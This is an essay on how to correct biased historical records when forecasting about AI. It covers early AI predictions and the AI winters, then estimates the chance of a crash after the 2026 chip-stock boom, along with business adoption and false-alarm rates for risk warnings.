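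Lighthill's survey was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. Haigh says that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill may still have meant what he wrote, since Agar finds that he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

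Lighthill approved of using AI for automation and for studying the brain. He condemned a middle category he called "building robots," which included much of the field's basic research. As evidence of inflated hopes, he cited letters scientists had sent him, which raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He didn't name the writers or say how many there were, so the report doesn't show how common such hopes were.

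He did add a qualification that a forecaster should remember. Some published predictions, he wrote, had gone even further than most researchers expected.

In his reply, Michie complained that Lighthill hadn't consulted the leading Americans, although the United States supported at least 20 times as much AI research as Britain. John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific aim, which was to understand how any system, living or not, could represent information and solve problems. But McCarthy conceded that some researchers had published mistaken predictions, and he asked them to express future hopes "in a more guarded form."

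### How common was the optimism?

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, may never have made the most extreme prediction of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere. It misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald," and claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months at a time, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

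In this case an enthusiastic journalist, rather than a satirist, exaggerated the hype. But Minsky was optimistic himself, and in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field is better evidence than any quotation. Asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50, Muehlhauser reports. The optimists were a minority in 1972, though some of the others may have lost confidence since the 1950s.

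Most early AI papers contain no predictions about timing, and Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. A few skeptics still voiced their doubts. In 1961, when McCarthy urged John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic, Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted." Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

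If optimists were ten times as likely as everyone else to publish a date, the published record would badly misrepresent a field like the one in the survey:

(27 × 10) / (27 × 10 + 73) ≈ 0.79

The recording ratio of 10 is invented, but it shows how optimists could be about a quarter of researchers and still make nearly four-fifths of the published predictions. But the optimists had unusual influence. Simon and Minsky helped found two of the three leading American laboratories, and McCarthy, who founded the third, probably shared their early hopes.

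### Was there a first AI winter?

Drew McDermott and other senior AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984. They worried that a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, had raised expectations too high. Writers have since applied the term to the 1970s as well.

Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its annual growth therefore rose from about 19 percent to about 23 percent during the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print during the 1970s, although attacks on AI would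 have contributed to that.

Haigh thinks the story of an AI winter in the 1970s owes a lot to how concentrated funding had been. The Pentagon's research agency had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding research without a direct military purpose. Any slowdown hit those laboratories hardest, and their researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. If Haigh is right, the gloomy account of the 1970s comes largely from insiders who had lost easy funding.

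There is also good evidence that the slump was real, at least in some places. The US government stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and funding for neural network research nearly disappeared after 1969. An overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities.

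Membership figures can't refute any of this, because joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. Haigh gives no yearly totals for AI funding and calls his figures a first step. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" and says the promise of applications sustained overall funding. The evidence is consistent with a severe slump in Britain and in a few subjects while the field as a whole kept growing.

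The later winter is much less controversial. By one estimate, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Haigh writes in a later Communications of the ACM column that the collapse of this bubble began a two-decade slump. Expert systems did have some value, as one at Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

AI's first two booms don't fit well with the usual explanation for AI winters, which is that researchers promise human-level machines and disappoint their funders. The first boom produced the boldest predictions but no clear slump across the field. The second ended in a slump, but searches for published predictions of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products. Forecasters should therefore consider whether AI products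 earn enough to justify the investment, as well as what researchers say about superintelligence.

### Databases of predictions

A large collection of forecasts seems like a good way to avoid selective quotation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, paid contractors to search for published predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 that gave a date for AI's arrival. They found that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

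AI Impacts, a research group, later published a version of the collection with 65 forecasts. Muehlhauser sorted them by who had made them, and 46 came from just three groups:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists.
- Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists who had been talking to one another since the 1990s.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

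The searchers knew some of these people's work especially well. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser found several forecasts that weren't in the collection, and suspects that people with different contacts would have assembled a different collection.

The futurists also can't count as 18 independent witnesses. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size would make them worth about two:

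18 / (1 + 17 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

Because the database shows only what people who published dates tended to say, it can't establish that AI researchers have always expected success in about 20 years. The 1972 survey suggests that most of them didn't.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by choosing the questions in advance. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from the prediction platform Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts when 69 of the 111 questions had been resolved. This kind of scoring penalizes forecasts that were too cautious as much as those that were too bold.

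### Seventy years of AI as a guide for investors

In August 2026, Deutsche Bank published a report with 14 lessons for investors to mark the 70th anniversary of the workshop that launched AI research. According to 张's Chinese news summary, *人工智能70年* ("70 years of artificial intelligence"), the bank describes AI's history as alternating between boom and bust. One lesson is that leading methods get replaced, as happened to expert systems and could happen to today's language models. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. The computing power used to train major AI systems grew about 1.4-fold a year before the deep learning era and has grown about fourfold a year since.

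The bank's lesson about share prices is weaker. The bank matches nearly every peak in American share valuations with a new technology: electricity in 1899, radio and cars in 1929, electronics in 1966, the internet in 2000 and now AI. But some important technology is almost always spreading, so it is easy to find one for each peak in hindsight. Personal computers began to spread in the early 1980s, when American shares were cheap. A fair test would start from a list of technologies and count how many arrived without a peak in valuations.

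### Forecasts that progress would stall

Skeptics also made predictions. Dreyfus thought that significant progress on two of his four kinds of intelligent activity would require computers "of an entirely different sort." Lighthill wrote that machine recognition of handwriting seemed completely out of reach, and he doubted that general-purpose translation programs would become commercially valuable.

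Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks by the late 1990s, within the 25 years that Lighthill's forecasts covered. Millions of people now use machine translation. Dreyfus's forecast is harder to score, because neural networks work very differently from the programs he criticized but still run on digital computers. Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do. Muehlhauser cites one comparison in which a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, which AI researchers used in the 1950s.

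More recent doubts have become outdated much faster. Dreyfus listed four areas in which AI was stagnating: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski (May 2024) noted in the course slides *Alchemy and AI* that neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

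Skeptics have also been right. McCarthy wrote that he would lose a £250 bet with the chess master David Levy if chess programs hadn't improved enough by 1978. Levy beat the leading program that year and won the bet. Expert forecasts have erred in both directions. Levermore (2023) compared progress with forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI experts and judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics.

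Nobody appears to have compiled failed skeptical forecasts as thoroughly as failed boasts, so the two error rates can't yet be compared. One reason is that a forecast like "out of reach," unlike "within ten years," gives no date, so a database of arrival dates has no place for it. Early attacks on AI also reached a wider audience than attacks on its critics. Dreyfus's paper became a best seller for RAND and grew into a book, but Papert's list of Dreyfus's mistakes was an unfinished draft marked "not for distribution."

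## Correcting the base rates in current AI forecasts

In *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*, Ren and Reinicke (January 2026) reported a comparison between the AI rally and ten stock market bubbles since 1900. The ten bubbles lasted just over two and a half years on average, and prices rose 244 percent from trough to peak. The comparison may help someone guess how long a bubble lasts, but it can't help them judge whether AI is one, because the list contains only bubbles.

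A forecaster who wants a usable crash rate could work through six steps:

1. Fix the outcome and the time span before looking at any cases. "AI shares will crash" could become "an index of AI shares will fall at least 40 percent from a high within two years."
2. List past cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every industry whose shares doubled in two years.
3. Trace source descent, and count accounts that copy one another as one.
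4. Grade each source's motive. Ask what the writer stood to gain, and whether anyone can check the claim.
5. Vary the recording ratio over a wide range.
6. Report the range of answers, and only then adjust for the facts of the present case.

Tracing reports to their original source matters even for day-old news. AI shares fell on December 4, 2026, after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) credits "media reports" for the figure. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, credits The Wall Street Journal via CNBC. Someone who saw the figure in a dozen places that day had probably seen one source. The reported cause of the fall also varied by outlet. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp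 drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) put Nvidia's late quarterly filing first.

Opinions are no more independent than news reports. Ren and Reinicke report that more than 12,000 articles mentioned an "AI bubble" in November 2025. If the errors in any two of those articles had a correlation of 0.5, all of the articles together would provide about as much evidence as two independent opinions.

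Both pessimists and optimists about AI may have motives for their forecasts. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* quotes Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, who sees a "slim to none" chance that the AI rally will avoid a bust. It also cites Goldman Sachs, which expects an AI "supercycle" lasting several years. Grantham has a reputation for predicting crashes, and investment banks earn fees when companies sell shares. The article credits Grantham with calling the dot-com and housing bubbles but doesn't count his wrong predictions, which a forecaster would also need to know.

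### An AI crash, starting from three to one

In Warren and Gildea's count of technology booms that needed construction, the recorded odds are three busts to one quiet ending. The corrected odds are the recorded odds divided by the recording ratio, which is how many times more likely a bust is to be recorded than a quiet ending.

| Chance of recording a bust, compared with a quiet ending | Corrected odds of a bust | Chance of a bust |
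|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The same | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 3 times as high | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 0.6 to 1 | 38% |
| 10 times as high | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

These ratios are hypothetical, chosen only to test how sensitive the answer is to them. Nobody appears to have measured the actual ratio for Gildea's list.

Lists of technologies may lean toward busts. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the 73 percent figure for 51 innovations. According to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, the bubbles were larger for better-known innovations. Publicity may inflate bubbles, or a big bubble may make an innovation famous. Either way, a list of famous technologies will make crashes look worse than they were across all technologies.

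Price data offer a check, since Greenwood and colleagues' 21 crashes in 40 American run-ups give a rate of 53 percent. The recording ratio that would bring Gildea's figure down to that level is about 2.7:

3 / (21 / 19) ≈ 2.7

That shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the ratio, because the two studies measured crashes differently. But a ratio of ten looks too high for this question, since it would put the bust rate for construction booms at less than half the rate for industries in general.

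In June 2026, with chip shares at their peak, a forecaster could reasonably have started from 53 percent and reported a range of 25 to 75 percent. The low end allows for the small number of separate waves of booms in the price data, and the high end is Gildea's uncorrected count. I don't think the historical record supports a narrower range.

### Facts about AI that should move the estimate

A feature of the AI boom, however impressive, should raise the estimated chance of a crash only if it was more common in past booms that crashed than in those that didn't. Suppose 60 percent of the booms that crashed had a certain warning sign, compared with 40 percent of the others. Seeing that sign in AI multiplies the odds of a crash by 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the estimate from 53 to about 63 percent.

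This test makes AI's fast-growing revenue less reassuring. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103 percent in a year, to $115.8 billion. But in the American data, sales growth didn't distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, although it had some predictive power abroad. Shares can crash while sales are growing quickly if investors had already paid for even faster growth.

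Profits are a somewhat better argument for calm. The Next Web points out that Nvidia was trading at about 41 times its expected earnings, whereas Cisco reached 200 times earnings in 2000. A stock with a lower price relative to earnings has less room to fall. Revenue and profits also matter a great deal to a different forecast, of whether the companies will survive and customers will keep using the data centers.

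The speed of the rise, however, suggests a higher crash risk. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, rose from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record 14,635 on June 22, 2026. This very probably met Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up, and they found that crashes were more common when run-ups were abrupt or very large.

Debt should also raise the estimate somewhat, because a company that relies on borrowing can run out of money before its customers arrive. EconoFact notes that before the panic of 1873, American railroads had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Ren and Reinicke cite an estimate that Meta, Alphabet and Oracle would together need to raise $86 billion in 2026. Meta and Alphabet have large profits to draw on, so the danger is greater for smaller borrowers.

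Market concentration is a better guide to how much damage a crash would do than to how likely one is. Six large technology companies made up almost 30 percent of the S&P 500 at the start of 2026, a much smaller share than the 63 percent of the American market that railroads made up in 1900. In the 21 industry crashes since 1928, the wider market lost an average of 13 percent over two years. A crash in AI shares could easily do more harm.

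Together, these facts would have justified raising the June estimate from 53 percent to 60 or 65. The increase is a judgment, because nobody has measured how much each fact should count.

### When the fall has already begun

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the chip index lost 20.6 percent in July, 15.4 percent in October and 11.7 percent in November. Its worst day was November 5, when it fell 12.25 percent. On November 20 it closed at 8,409, 42.5 percent below its June record. By the close on December 4 it had recovered to 9,362, which was 36 percent below the record but still up 32 percent for the year.

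Whether this counts as a crash depends on how the first step of the procedure measures the fall. On daily closing prices, the index fell more than 40 percent below its record in November. Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns, and at the end of November the index was only 35.5 percent below its record. The broader market had fallen much less. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that on November 5 the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent.

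Losses were uneven even among AI companies. Nvidia lost a quarter of its value in November, while Broadcom, another chip company, lost less than 1 percent. Anthropic held its initial public offering on November 19, the day before the chip index fell 10.7 percent. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, and the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in such an offering, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

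The 53 percent crash rate applies to an industry that has just completed a run-up. For one that has already fallen by more than a third, a forecaster can instead count the 40 American run-ups again, using the largest fall the study lists for each.

| Largest fall within two years of the run-up | Industries | Share of all 40 | Share of those that fell by more than a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third | 21 | 53% | 100% |
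| 40% or more | 21 | 53% | 100% |
| 58% or more | 12 | 30% | 57% |

No industry's fall stopped between 32 and 44 percent, and every industry that fell as far as chip shares had by December went on to fall more than 40 percent. This pattern doesn't always hold in the foreign data, where a fall that followed a run-up in Spain stopped at 38 percent.

The last row is more useful. The median bust in Gildea's list was a fall of 58 percent. The chance of a fall that large would have been about 30 percent in June, but by December it was 57 percent. Five of the 12 deepest falls came from the dot-com era. Giving each of the eight waves of crashes equal weight, to limit the influence of that one episode, lowers the figure to 51 percent, so even odds are a reasonable estimate. A 58 percent fall would take the chip index to about 6,150, another 34 percent below its level on December 4.

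In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20 percent in a single month, as chip shares did in July. This match is less informative than it looks, because the study doesn't report how often such months occurred in industries that didn't crash. The match would be alarming if such months were rare in those industries.

Share prices and investment can also fall at different times. In January 2026, analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to spend roughly $440 billion over the next year. Later estimates for 2026 were $660 billion to $690 billion, and by December Global Rift put the four companies' plans at more than $740 billion. During the Railway Mania, spending on construction peaked two years after share prices did. If AI follows the same course, a fall in spending might not show up until 2028.

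Credit markets could give an earlier warning. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that on November 5 the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data center capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

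Revenue would have to grow quickly to support the construction already planned. Warren and Gildea calculate that covering the cost of the data centers committed for the next two years would take growth of 64 percent a year. At that rate, revenue should rise by almost 9 percent in two months:

1.64^(1/6) ≈ 1.086

OpenAI's revenue didn't rise in October and November. Two months at one company prove little, and some of its customers may have moved to competitors. Another six months of flat revenue across the industry would be a much stronger reason to expect spending to fall.

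### Adoption and risk

For adoption, the outcome to forecast could be that half of American businesses use AI in at least one function by the end of 2028, as measured by the Census Bureau. The recent trend points to that date or about a year later. The most useful base rate would be the share of technologies that went on to reach half of businesses after reaching a quarter. The historical datasets can't supply it, because they leave out many technologies that stalled.

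Suppose nine in ten such technologies in the records went on to reach half. If successes were three times as likely to be recorded as failures, the true share would be 75 percent. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 47 percent. The nine in ten is invented, so these figures only illustrate how far the records could overstate the true share. For a forecast two years ahead, the Census trend is a better guide than any of these datasets.

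For risk, the nearest thing to a base rate is the share of false alarms among the settled cases on Hansen and Tickner's list, which is 12 to 50 percent. Critics of regulation supplied that list, so false alarms may have been more likely than sound warnings to get onto it. But critics had no reason to list false alarms that everyone ignored. If either kind of case could have been up to three times as likely to be listed as the other, the range widens to between 4 and 75 percent.

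A range like that can still settle some decisions, though nobody can use it to judge a new warning. Even at the top of the range, a quarter of the warnings would be sound. A precaution would then be worth taking, on average, if its drawbacks amounted to less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent if the warning were sound. This applies to warnings that resemble the ones on the list, such as a claim that a chatbot harms its users' health.

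No usable base rate remains for human extinction caused by AI, because a record written by survivors can't contain such a case. There is also none for AI that outperforms people at every kind of work, which has no precedent. Forecasters have to rely instead on evidence about AI systems, including tests of what they can do and records of how they behave.

### Can forecasters agree on a reference class?

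Someone who dislikes a base rate can usually find another reference class that gives a different one. *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) compares AI spending with spending on canals, railroads, electrification and fiber optics, which usually went too far and caused massive losses. Kedrosky also calls the present boom historically rare, because government, technology, real estate and credit are all driving it at once, and says that perhaps only the railroads are comparable. These comparisons can help explain how a boom might fail, but they can't show how likely failure is, because the first uses cases that are famous for overspending and the second leaves only one case.

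Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that forecasters should stop using the phrase "outside view". In his experience, people apply it to trend lines, surveys of experts, intuition and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. The phrase gives these methods the good reputation of reference class forecasting, which he thinks accounts for only about 20 percent of its uses. He accepts reference classes but wants people to call a comparison an analogy when the sample is small or the resemblance is loose. By that standard, comparing AI with the Railway Mania is an analogy, and the 40 industry run-ups are a fairly small reference class.

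Kokotajlo also complains that people who notice a bias adjust their estimate by an amount that feels right, without considering biases in the other direction. A forecaster using the procedure above does this if they pick a recording ratio of three because it sounds moderate. Reporting results for a wide range of ratios, including some below 1, makes the guesswork visible, but only a second list, such as the price data, can remove it.

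Some readers disagreed with Kokotajlo. One pointed out that people misuse plenty of valuable terms, including "truth," and recommended just asking what someone means by "outside view." Kokotajlo called this advice very sensible but stood by his stronger version. I think the milder advice is enough if forecasters follow it.

Forecasters can use a rough test to rule out the worst reference classes. A class is most reliable when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A new library easily meets this standard in a class of 186 other building projects. Chip shares meet it reasonably well in a class of industries whose shares have doubled, since those industries already range from tobacco to software. Advanced AI doesn't meet it in a class made up of novels, radio and television. When several classes pass the test but give different answers, the forecaster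 should report the disagreement.

### Revisionists, critics and ignored warnings

Historians and economists who correct the old stories also have motives. An economist who believes that market prices already reflect the available information has a reason to find that tulip buyers were sensible. A historian can build a reputation by overturning a famous story. Their evidence therefore needs the same checking. For example, Garber's 16 percent limit on the fall in rare tulip prices holds up poorly.

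The same set of figures can sometimes support both sides of an argument. Greenwood and colleagues found unremarkable average returns after run-ups, and the same table shows a 53 percent crash rate. A defender of efficient markets can quote the returns and a critic can quote the crash rate, but an investor needs both figures.

A hostile source may also know more than anyone else. Odlyzko was right about internet traffic when the industry was wrong, and anyone who dismissed him as a pessimist would have missed the best data available. The December 2026 reports about OpenAI included an internal revenue target, which must have come from someone with access to the company's plans. That person may have had a grudge, but the number can still be correct. A source's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it hardly matters once someone has checked it.

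People can easily use the correction for biased records as an excuse to ignore warnings. The correction applies to the share of past booms that crashed, not to evidence that a particular company can't pay its debts. It also leaves considerable risk. An investor who assumed a recording ratio of ten in June 2026 would have put the chance of a bust at 23 percent. Chip shares then fell by more than 40 percent. One fall can't prove that 23 percent was too low, but a 23 percent chance of losing half the money was already a good reason not to invest all of it in chips.

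### Do base rates improve forecasts?

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, considers its results important evidence about how to forecast accurately. In one set of experiments, the team gave some volunteers less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases. These volunteers' forecasts of world events scored 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained volunteers. The training also taught several other techniques, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to base rates. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so they are a poor guide to forecasts about AI in 2040.

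Flyvbjerg's records of construction projects show that planners' own estimates are usually too low. That is a good reason to adjust them, but it doesn't show how accurate the adjusted forecasts are. Consultants raised the estimate for the Edinburgh tram to £400 million, but the city eventually opened a different, shorter route for about £776 million. The adjustment was in the right direction and probably far too small, although the change of route makes a fair comparison impossible.

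No one appears to have tested whether base rates improve forecasts about AI. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus could test this by choosing a set of AI questions in advance and dividing forecasters at random into three groups. One group would get no historical data, another the usual list of famous cases, and the third a list compiled without regard to outcome. If the third group didn't score better than the second, the correction wouldn't be worth the trouble for questions of that kind.
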